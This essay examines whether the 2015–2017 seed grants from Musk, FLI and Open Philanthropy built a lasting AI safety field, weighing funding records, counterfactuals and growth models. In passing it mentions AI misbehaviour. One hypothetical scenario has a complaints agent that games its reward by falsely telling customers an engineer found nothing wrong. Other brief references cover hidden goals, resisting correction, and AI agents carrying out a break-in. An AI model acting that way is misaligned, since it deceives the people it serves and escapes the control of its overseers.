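# Whether the 2015–2017 seed funding for AI safety research built a lasting field

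## The grants of 2015 to 2017 and what would make a field lasting

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. In the narrow sense, it covers systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, deliberate misuse, and the loss of human control over AI. The broad sense also includes making systems robust in unfamiliar situations, fair to the people they affect, and able to explain their decisions. Between 2015 and 2017, before the field had a steady source of money, a few donors paid for some of the first academic research on it. Most of this seed funding came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who gave through the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI), and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. People disagree about whether that money built the field that exists in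 2026, and judging its effect requires knowing what existed before it.

### The field before the grants

In 2014 two small organisations did nearly all AI safety research in the narrow sense. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a nonprofit outside the universities that approached the problem through mathematics and logic. It was founded in 2000, but according to Open Philanthropy it spent its early years mainly on writing and events, and turned to full-time technical research only in 2013.

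*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by AI Impacts, estimates that the two organisations together spent $1.75 million in 2014. (AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, itself received FLI money.) At $100,000 each for salary and overheads, that would pay for at most about 17 people, including managers and office staff. At the end of 2016, MIRI, the largest technical group, had only seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind probably had three or four full-time equivalents (FTE, a unit equal to one person working full time). Benjamin Todd, a writer on careers in the field, put the total at about 30 researchers in 2017, a figure that *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) repeats.

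The US National Science Foundation spent $194.58 million in 2015 on information and intelligent systems, the part of its computing budget most relevant to AI, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. That is about 110 times what FHI and MIRI spent in 2014.

The $1.75 million estimate covers only organisations that explicitly set out to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster from superintelligent machines. It leaves out computer scientists who worked on verification (proving that a program meets its specification), auditing or transparency for other reasons. If their work counts, a good deal of safety research was already under way in 2014, and nobody has a reliable estimate of its budget.

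The people who fit the narrow definition mostly knew one another. Many of them, and many of Open Philanthropy's staff, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed Open Philanthropy, disclosed in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that five applicants for FLI money and one of its own analysts had worked for FHI or held associate posts there. Two other GiveWell analysts shared a house with MIRI's director.

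### The 2015 round

FLI was a new, volunteer-run organisation when it held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk announced a $10 million gift soon afterwards, and FLI invited researchers to apply for a first portion of it. Tegmark (2015) reported almost 300 proposals and 37 winning teams in *And the winners are…*. The applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total, according to Open Philanthropy.

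Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced that it planned to award about $7 million, roughly the sum of the two. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, added that the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift would go to whatever areas proved most promising. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million. The difference is probably because FLI awarded less than it had planned, though it gives no explanation.

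On either figure, the average award was below $200,000, for projects lasting up to three years. The largest was £1 million for a new research centre to be run jointly by FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). FLI defined its subject broadly. Alongside three projects on how machines might learn what people want, it funded work on the economics of automation, human control of weapons, and robots that explain themselves. Open Philanthropy judged FLI's call for proposals to be the first to set out to fund mainstream academics on this subject.

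### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016 and became the main donor. Its principal grants were these:

| Recipient | Amount | Awarded | Term and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | August 2016 | Five years; launch of the centre |
| MIRI | $500,000 | August 2016 | One year; general support |
| FHI, Oxford | $1,995,425 (£1,620,452) | March 2017 | Reserves and new staff |
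| OpenAI | $30,000,000 | March 2017 | Three years; general support |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $1,337,600 | May 2017 | Four years; research and about three students |
| Mila, Montreal | $2,400,000 | July 2017 | Four years; research at two universities |
| MIRI | $3,750,000 | October 2017 | Three years; general support |
| UC Berkeley (Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan) | $1,450,016 | October 2017 | Four years; research and four students |

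The dates are award dates, and the funders' records disagree on only one of them. Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* dates the Mila grant to May 2017, while Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) dates it to July. Good Ventures is the foundation that created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell.

The eight grants total $47.0 million, almost two thirds of which went to OpenAI. It is debatable whether the OpenAI grant belongs in the total, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit that spent most of its effort on advancing AI in general. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", which included a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. The grant later became the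 most disputed of the eight. Without it the total is $17.0 million, spread over as many as five years. That figure still slightly overstates spending on AI safety, because the FHI grant also paid for a biosecurity researcher, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

About $10.7 million of the $17.0 million went to university computer scientists, most of it to the Berkeley centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. The other university grants paid for a modest share of well-known researchers' time. Levine and Dragan each committed about a fifth of their time, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who led Mila, said his group could make good use of only $400,000 a year for safety work, and it received that amount.

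Records of other donors are patchier. MIRI (2016) acknowledged $300,000 from Blake Borgeson shortly before its first Open Philanthropy grant. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell's research already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust had no connection with effective altruism, which bears on whether the work would have been funded anyway.

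### Four tests of a lasting field

Nearly all of the 2015–2017 grants were due to end by 2021. Almost any field looks healthy while its first grants last, but 2026 is late enough to ask whether this one can continue without them. A lasting field keeps its people and trains new ones. Its institutions survive or leave successors, its work appears in the main venues, and it no longer depends on its first donors.

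Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* and the second Berkeley grant paid for about seven graduate students, and the foundation said of both that it wanted to build a "pipeline" of young researchers. For that to work, some of those students have to stay with the subject and supervise students of their own. It is hard to decide who has stayed, because many researchers work on the same topics without thinking about catastrophe. Liang's first plans, as Open Philanthropy described them, included defending systems against inputs designed to fool them and building systems that estimate their own uncertainty. A student still working on these topics in 2026 has stayed in AI safety in the broad sense, but may never have worked on it in the narrow sense of preventing catastrophe.

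A centre's closure alone proves little about its contribution to the field, since a centre that shuts after its staff have founded others may have done more than one that merely stays open. Open Philanthropy gave even odds that within two years Russell's centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation. That is a sensible target for a start-up, but a two-year target can't show whether the centre would outlast its five-year grant.

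Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where their peers select the papers. Publication there matters because people other than the field's founders judge the work, and because young academics' careers depend on it. MIRI's research lacked such recognition. When Open Philanthropy tried to assess it in 2016, few people had the right background, since the work often fell outside any established academic subfield. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would give safety research a secure place within machine learning.

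In 2017 the field depended heavily on its first donors. AI Impacts noted that February that most of the money for academic technical research came through FLI, and that those grants would end in 2018, "potentially creating a funding cliff". In October Open Philanthropy set out to cover about half of MIRI's budget, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. In explaining its OpenAI grant, the foundation warned that an organisation with one dominant funder may end up answering mainly to that funder, and admitted that it was less comfortable with its share of other AI safety groups' budgets than with its share of OpenAI's. Of the four tests, independence from the first donors is the one whose failure a rich donor can most easily hide, because a group whose grants are steadily renewed looks much like an independent one until the renewals stop.

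### Three questions and three views

Arguments about the grants often treat three questions as one: whether a field exists, whether the money caused it, and whether the field does any good. The four tests measure only whether a field exists, so a field can pass them without doing any good. Phrenology had societies and journals in the nineteenth century and would have passed most of the tests for decades. Open Philanthropy also kept the existence of a field separate from its merit. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 partly because it thought the grant would increase the number of technical people who cared about the risks, though it doubted that the institute's main line of research would reduce them much.

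Whether the money caused the field depends on what would have happened without the grants. Suppose a man waters his lawn every evening in June, and by July it is green. If June was dry, the watering probably did it, but if it rained most days, the lawn would have been green anyway. To tell which, he needs to know the rainfall or look at a neighbour's lawn that nobody watered, because his own lawn would be green in either case.

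The closest thing to a comparison group for the grants is the 260 or so applicants whom FLI turned down in 2015. If they had gone into safety research as often as the winners did, the grants would seem to have made little difference to careers. A gap between the groups would be weaker evidence that the grants mattered, because FLI tried to pick the stronger proposals. But Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals, so outsiders have no list to work from.

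Some evidence suggests that the field's early growth had causes other than the grants. Spending on AI safety, narrowly defined, nearly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million, mostly because MIRI grew and the first safety researchers started work at companies. AI Impacts assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing that year, since university offices take months to pass money on. If so, the grant money did not contribute to the 2015 increase, though the publicity may have helped. Spending doubled again in 2016, to $6.6 million, partly because of the FLI grants.

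What would have happened without the money also differs from grant to grant. Russell did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely funder in the near future, although he had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. But Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects in the FLI round would have found support elsewhere. A grant can also speed up something that would have happened anyway. If a field appears in 2017 instead of 2022, it gains five years, which matter much more if the danger comes early than if it comes late.

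In its 2015 survey of the subject, before it had made most of its grants, Open Philanthropy warned that others might do the most important work once the risks were closer and easier to understand, which would make early efforts redundant. Its answer was that powerful systems might arrive sooner than expected, and that a mature research effort takes years to build.

Three views of the seed funding have emerged. One is that it founded the field by giving academics and students a reason to enter a subject that almost nobody else would fund at the time. Another is that the field would have arisen anyway, because AI was becoming powerful enough that companies, governments and universities would have had to study its dangers. The third is that the funding did harm, mainly by supporting a company that later sped up the development of the systems the donors feared.

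## The view that the early money founded the field

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that one of the foundation's proudest achievements is having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Berger worked mostly on global health and did not make the early AI grants. He writes that he initially doubted the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. But he now runs the foundation and raises money for it, so he has reasons to think well of its past.

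Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that the foundation paid for academic research, institutions and training instead of campaigning for particular laws because it did not know which laws would help. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might make a catastrophe less likely, but it might also favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might ease conflict between states by making them richer, but it might also leave too little time to prepare. The foundation let grantees follow their own ideas and funded many who disagreed with one another about what the danger was. Karnofsky had already argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that getting more technically trained people to think about the risks could be useful even if the first research projects came to nothing.

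Put at its strongest, the case that this money founded the field has four premises:

1. In 2015 hardly anyone else was paying for the work.
2. Grants that outside experts had reviewed made the subject respectable to academics.
3. The first people funded went on to lead research and to teach others.
4. A field grows from its existing members, so people who enter early add more to its eventual size than people who enter late.

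If all four hold, a few million dollars in 2015 could account for much of a field that now receives hundreds of millions a year.

### Who else was paying

Karnofsky looked for other funders in 2016 and found few. Musk was turning his attention and significant funding to OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on a similar scale, and he thought the interested government funders worked under heavy constraints. A year later, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, reported little change in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He had thought that growing public attention might well bring in many new donors, but he had seen few. This is fairly good evidence because it shows what other philanthropists did when they had the chance.

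Companies could also fund safety research, however. Karnofsky conceded that well-funded AI labs had shown interest in the risks and might end up covering every important angle. In his 2017 talk, Dewey praised joint research by OpenAI and DeepMind on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Open Philanthropy had no direct role in that research, and RLHF later became a standard way to train chatbots.

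Defenders of the founding view can answer that OpenAI had money from Musk and Open Philanthropy, so one side of the collaboration partly depended on the same donors. They can also point out that company research does not by itself create an academic field. A field needs professors who can take students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others, which Dewey called a chicken-and-egg problem. A company can hire people who already have the skills, but it has little reason to pay for the rest. The founding view is therefore stronger for universities than for companies, though even at Berkeley, Russell also had money from DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust.

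### Outside review and academic respectability

Karnofsky thought that AI and machine learning gave researchers little incentive, "culturally and institutionally", to engage with the risks. Clumsy advocacy could have made matters worse. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), written for the foundation, examines the history of young fields, including cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates of both appealed to the public before they had done much science, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thinks it plausible that the resulting hostility stunted the growth of both fields.

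In FLI's more cautious 2015 round, a panel of experts chose the winners. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had chosen them. A grant that other AI researchers have approved on technical grounds carries much more weight in a university department than a cheque from a billionaire worried about AI.

There may have been little hostility to overcome, though. In early 2016 Karnofsky's team sought conversations with 35 AI researchers, deliberately including sceptics, and spoke to 25. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been hostile declined to talk. Dewey also found academics easier to interest than he had expected. After a workshop for grantees and possible grantees, he noted that they were exploring ideas close to their earlier work. He was pleased, but they would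 also have stayed close to their earlier work if they were just describing research they would have done anyway as safety research to get a grant.

Not all the money went through an outside panel. Dewey called the foundation's own grants to academics "relationship-based", and these grants totaled more than the whole FLI round.

Supporters of this view reply that goodwill alone does not produce research. Most of the people Karnofsky's team talked to had spent no significant time studying the risks, and grants could pay for some of that work. FLI's 2015 grants may also have contributed to the goodwill seen in 2016. New fields tend to draw on neighbouring ones; many of the first bioethicists, for example, were theologians or philosophers. Researchers who only relabelled their existing work have little reason to keep the label once the grant ends, so what grantees published afterwards is better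 evidence than what they proposed.

### What the first grantees did next

Berger writes that the foundation supported people and organisations that went on to do "field-defining work". But most of the successes it advertises came from later grants. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives nine groups of examples from a decade of grants. They include Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme that first received money in 2019. Only one group features a recipient of the large 2016 and 2017 grants, Percy Liang of Stanford, who created Cybench. Evaluators use Cybench to test AI models' hacking ability before new models come out.

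The same problem affects Berger's remarks about Redwood Research, a safety group that helped analyse a break-in by AI agents in July 2026. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is probably right, but Redwood was founded in 2021, so its existence is evidence for the effect of later grants.

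Some early grantees, including Russell and Bengio, were also leading AI researchers before they received seed money, so their later prominence is not a result of it. Berger and Oehlsen observe that both have turned their work toward safety, but so has Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who had no seed grant.

The argument that early money founded the field is stronger for students than for professors. Dewey expected much of the best research to come from PhD students, because they would start on the subject early and have time to try many approaches. A grant can also change more for a student with no reputation than for a professor who could get money for almost anything. Only the students' later careers can show whether the grants made that difference.

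### Why early entrants might count for more

The founding view depends most on its fourth premise, because the seed funding was small by later standards. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone. That is about fifteen times the total of the FLI round and the main 2016–2017 grants, excluding OpenAI's. If someone who entered the field in 2016 added no more to it than someone who enters in 2026, later money would explain nearly all of the field's size.

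Asya Bergal, who works on the foundation's grants for recruitment and training, gives the basic reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). A person who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend into the field for life nearly doubles their own contribution. The effect can repeat, as when a researcher trains two students who each train two more, adding six people to the field. An earlier start leaves time for more rounds of training.

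MATS is Berger's main example of such growth. It began as a side project of Stanford students, with a first grant of $250,000, five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

Bergal's own data complicate this view. In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked for the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named something her team was funding. The most common answers were university student groups (25%) and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours (20%). Only nine people, or 3%, named FHI. Neither MIRI nor Russell's Berkeley centre is on the list of answers that at least five people gave, though 11% cited the writing of MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. If students mostly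 recruit other students, the number of established researchers may matter less than the premise requires. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that progress in AI has also significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety.

New researchers need people to train them, and Coefficient Giving reports that newcomers often have trouble finding mentors. When interest rose after ChatGPT's release, the field could absorb new people only as fast as existing researchers could supervise them. Early entrants may therefore have affected how fast the field grew, even if they recruited nobody themselves.

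The survey cannot test that argument, and it is also weak evidence on recruitment. It covered people who had entered the field or were close to entering, and someone who credits a student group might have found another way in. For example, BlueDot Impact has taught AI safety courses to nearly 1,000 people who now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

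### Right about AI, and right about the grants

After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that he worried speculation about AI would distract the movement from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) now finds it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He discloses that he works for Coefficient Giving, though he joined its Abundance and Growth Fund, not its AI team.

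His old reasoning supports the claim that few others would have funded the field. He had assumed that if the danger were serious, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and he saw that they were not. Donors who thought the same way would not have replaced the money from Musk or Open Philanthropy.

But being right about AI progress does not show that the grants worked. Matthews's examples are Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who all became influential in AI safety. In 2015, Olah already worked at Google, Askell was studying for a philosophy PhD and Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Matthews says they personally bet heavily on the importance of AI, but does not attribute their success to a grant.

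In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called the foundation's early view of AI and its investments in field-building "very prescient in hindsight", but also gave "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending" as one reason the foundation had been slow to spend more. The blogger henryaj replied to Matthews in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that being right may have led people to help build what they feared.

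### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the founding view is that without the grants there would be no field in 2026. The weak version is that a field would exist anyway, but the grants brought it forward by some years and shaped what it studied. Berger's word "jumpstarted" suggests the strong version, but in the Stanford Social Innovation Review he wrote only that the field is "better placed than it would have been otherwise" to meet demand from companies and policymakers. Writing similarly about field-building in general, 80,000 Hours credits language models with some of the growth but doubts the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruitment and training.

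The strong version is hard to defend. It requires that nobody else would have filled the gap in eleven years, even after ChatGPT, but companies and newly interested researchers are both plausible substitutes. The weak version is compatible with such substitutes, but it requires an estimate of how many years the field gained, which Berger does not give.

Bioethics is a useful precedent for the weak version. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised moral questions that American doctors' organisations largely left alone. Scholars took them up, many at centres that the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations helped fund. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and they used a textbook by scholars from the Kennedy Institute of Ethics because little else existed.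 In Europe, medical societies kept control of the subject, and bioethicists had less influence. The demand for bioethics already existed, but the foundations helped decide who would meet it and in what terms.

If AI safety followed the same pattern, companies and governments would have wanted safety researchers by the 2020s whatever happened in 2015, and the grants would have influenced what those researchers already knew. Dewey's priorities were reward learning (how a system can learn what people want when nobody can specify it as a simple target) and reliability in situations unlike those it trained on. The precedent is only suggestive, since Muehlhauser chose his cases partly for their resemblance to AI safety and their good written histories, and historians seldom write about fields that failed to grow. He also thought the funders of bioethics "got lucky".

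### What the view predicts

If the grants founded the field or sped up its development, the students they supported should have stayed in AI safety at a higher rate than similar students without grants. Many of today's research leaders should have trained under a seed-funded researcher, and many of today's research groups should be the funded centres or their offshoots. Safety papers should also have become more common at the main machine learning conferences within a few years of the grants, well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

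The strong version also implies that few people or groups entered the field without some connection to the grants. The weak version is compatible with many such entrants, as long as most of them came later or worked on problems that the first grantees had helped to define. Both versions would be wrong if the growth began only after 2022 and the new researchers were neither taught by the early grantees nor influenced by their ideas.

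## The view that the field would have arisen anyway

People who hold this view argue that if the donors had kept their money, others would have built an AI safety field once AI became powerful enough to need one. They can still accept that the grants paid for research nobody else would have funded in 2016.

The argument is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, would have led to AI safety research without philanthropic funding. Deep learning took over AI research in the 2010s and produced useful systems that failed in ways anyone could see. Companies had to fix the failures to sell their products, academics who already studied reliability turned to the new systems, and leading scientists became worried as the systems improved.

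### Products that have to do what people want

A neural network learns from examples, so it can go badly wrong even if its code has no mistakes. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had led it to post racist messages. Failures like this cost companies money and damage their reputations, whether or not anyone at the company thinks AI could cause a catastrophe.

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. If its makers reward it only for removing dust, it may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Preventing this takes reward learning, one of Dewey's priorities at Open Philanthropy, so a company that wants to sell such a robot has to work on it too.

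A sceptical commenter under Matthews's 2026 essay applied the same reasoning to existing safety groups. He thought anyone trying to make a reliable AI product would have strong reasons to do the kind of work Redwood Research does. He also thought companies would have taken up interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs, because customers don't want a black box. But he admitted he knew little about what the field does, and he named no company that had done such work independently of it.

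Someone who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics gave better evidence in another forum discussion. Their team had to build extra models to catch unusual scans and to check that each image showed the right body part, the right way up. They argued that every large company using deep learning had similar problems and a strong financial reason to solve them.

The same commenter thought commercial demand had done much less for interpretability. Research on explaining AI decisions had grown quickly, partly because European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation in some cases. But most of it aimed to increase users' trust, and the commenter thought over 90% of it had very little value for understanding how the models work. A hospital may be satisfied with a plausible account of which inputs influenced the model's decision, but someone worried that a system has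 hidden goals needs to know what it computed.

The commercial argument works best for failures that customers notice. It is weaker for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage, because the company loses nothing from that failure until it happens.

### Academic work that was already under way

University researchers had worked on parts of the problem for years. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 forum post, lists nine examples. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. Russell co-wrote a paper on it in 2000, fifteen years before FLI funded him. Another is TAMER (2009), which trained a system on a person's feedback, much as RLHF later did with chatbots. A third is adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it. None of the three depended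 on the seed grants.

The post also tries to estimate how much this work adds up to. It puts the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and then asks what share of their work helps to control very advanced AI:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C and S are the shares of AI research devoted to capabilities and to short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps in the long term. Capabilities research can help short-term safety because a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both unsafe and not much use. The post then counts a unit of this academic work as a fifth as valuable as work aimed directly at the problem.

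Even with that discount, a small share of the academics could match the dedicated field. The post cites a count of about 110 AI researchers who published dedicated safety work in 2019. If each academic contributed a fifth as much, 550 of them would equal that group, which is between 0.5% and 0.7% of all the academics. But the discount is a guess. One commenter would not have been too surprised if research done without catastrophe in mind lost 98% of its value, in which case it would take 5% to 7% of the academics.

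Buck Shlegeris, who later founded Redwood, replied that dedicated safety researchers did about 70% of the useful work. He pointed out that the post found nine academic contributions in two decades, then named two from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more important. The post's author declared being a PhD student as a conflict of interest. Shlegeris, who worked outside the universities, had the opposite interest. Still, even his figure leaves 30% of the useful work to people who were mostly not trying to prevent a catastrophe, which is enough for some kind of field to grow from.

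In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety is an extension of older safety engineering, such as that for aircraft and nuclear plants. The risk addressed most often in these papers was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, such as a system resisting correction or rewriting itself. The number of papers rose from 2016, which the reviewers assume was partly due to deep learning. But the first grants reached universities at about the same time, so the timing fits either explanation. The review's method also favoured the broad sense of safety, since the reviewers searched for words like "robust" and mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the narrow work appears.

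The broad field is large. Carlini (2019), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted over 1,000 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences against them. Waseda University's *New pages* reports that his list had 13,697 papers when he stopped updating it in 2025. The seed grants can have paid for only a tiny part of this work.

A smaller case shows how easily a count of research can overstate the donors' effect. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Jacob Steinhardt, a former student of Percy Liang's, objected that the database included work he had done with Liang on proving that neural networks resist attack, but left out similar work by Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon University. Liang, unlike Kolter, had one of Open Philanthropy's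 main early grants. Anyone who judged the grants by that list would have credited them with a line of research that was also progressing without them.

### When the scientists became worried

Geoffrey Hinton best fits the claim that leading scientists became worried once they saw what AI could do. He left Google in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. Bengio had received seed money since 2017, but he too made safety his main subject only in 2023. Advances in AI seem to have influenced both men more than grants did.

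Other scientists changed their minds earlier. The 2020 post listed ten influential AI researchers who supported work on the problem, including Russell, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, though according to the post many offered only verbal approval. Their support came two years before ChatGPT, so very capable chatbots cannot explain it. Five years of conferences, grants and argument may have influenced them as much as progress in AI did.

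The commenter under Matthews's essay thought the idea of dangerous AI didn't need a movement to spread it, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already done so decades before. In his view, the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings anyway. That is plausible for public concern, but scientists who are worried about AI also need a problem to work on, which films don't provide.

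### What a head start is worth

The grants' long-term effect depends on how new people entered the field. Suppose the grants doubled the field from 50 people to 100 in 2016, and that it grew by 21% a year with or without them. These numbers are invented except for the growth rate, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) fitted to estimates of full-time technical staff from 2010 to 2025.

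One possibility is that people enter the field only through those already in it, as when a researcher trains students. Each year's growth is then proportional to the field's size. Without the grants, the field grows 21% a year and takes ln 2 / ln 1.21, or about 3.6 years, to double to 100 people. The grants' head start stays at 3.6 years, because the field grows at the same rate with or without them.

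Now suppose that in 2022 a new chatbot amazes the world and 1,000 outsiders join, whether or not the grants were made.

| | Without grants | With grants | Ratio | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 100 | 2 | 3.6 years |
| 2022, before the outsiders join | 157 | 314 | 2 | 3.6 years |
| 2022, after the outsiders join | 1,157 | 1,314 | 1.14 | 8 months |

The outsiders cut the head start from 3.6 years to about eight months. The grants still added 157 people, some with six years' experience, but those people are now a small part of the field.

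The answer changes again if outsiders can't join without someone to teach them. If each existing researcher can train three newcomers, the smaller field takes in about 470 people and the larger about 940, so the larger field remains twice the size of the smaller. Coefficient Giving reports this kind of mentor shortage, and it is the best reason to think that the early grants still mattered after ChatGPT. The two views therefore disagree about how many people came from outside and whether they could have learned the subject without the people already in it.

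The 21% growth rate is uncertain because it comes from a model that assumes each organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it opened, which overstates the size of the early field. The model estimates that the field had about 50 people in 2015. A reader who was there remembered at most 30, and the model's author agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to the estimated 600 or so in 2025 is about 35% a year, and at that rate doubling the field's size would put it only 2.3 years ahead. But both rates include people who came from outside the field, so growth from within must have been slower, which would make a head start last longer.

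The spread of Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise long calculations, is an example of both kinds of growth. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, used epidemic models to study how the diagrams spread after 1949. In the early years, physicists almost always learned the method from someone who already used it, which is growth from within. Textbooks later made this personal contact less necessary. But the method spread especially fast in Japan, where physicists had already developed similar methods and new institutions were helping them share information. Academics who worked on robustness before 2015 were in a similar position to the Japanese physicists. They could pick up the new questions quickly, but somebody still had to bring the questions to them.

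*Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012), a survey of such models, reports that a field can grow almost linearly through either frequent contact between researchers or heavy recruitment from outside. Total numbers therefore can't show which kind of growth took place. That requires finding out how individual people entered the field and who taught them.

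### An imagined history without the early movement

The main reply to this view is that safety research would have come, but too late. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, illustrates this with an imagined history. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, Hinton and Russell never worry, and nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction.

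In this scenario, AI develops more slowly at first. Cloud companies sell language models as dull infrastructure and leave customers to deal with bad outputs. A telephone company's automated agent, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. Companies respond to such incidents by adding dashboards. A few labs eventually study why systems pursue the wrong objective, because breakdowns cost money. When companies discover how much better large models are, powerful chips are already plentiful, so AI improves much faster than it did in reality, and it is probably too late by the time safety looks urgent.

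Manheim says that his story is not evidence. He wrote it to answer people who blame the safety movement for starting the AI race, and he chose every event in it. A story can still show that two claims are consistent. In this one, companies take up safety research for their own reasons, as the sceptics expect, and it still fails. The sceptics' argument is therefore incomplete, because a field that would have arisen anyway might have arisen too late. Whether a delay matters depends on how fast AI advances, since a five-year delay in safety research does no harm if AI is also five years late.

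However, Manheim's story is a poor defence of the grants because it removes far more than the seed money. DeepMind was founded in 2010, *Superintelligence* was published in 2014 and OpenAI was founded in 2015, all before Open Philanthropy made its main grants. If only the seed money had been missing, FHI, MIRI and DeepMind's few safety researchers could all still have been at work in 2016, and the field would have looked much more like the real one than the one Manheim imagines.

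### A field, or this field

Without the 2015–2017 seed funding, some research on AI safety would very likely still exist in 2026, but it is much harder to believe that the present field would exist, with the same questions and at the same stage. "The field would have arisen anyway" can mean either claim.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who helped build the early safety community, made it possible to compare the two in 2020. He scored research areas out of ten for how neglected they had been in 2015, how neglected they were in 2020, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. These are some of his scores, where a higher number means more neglected:

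| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
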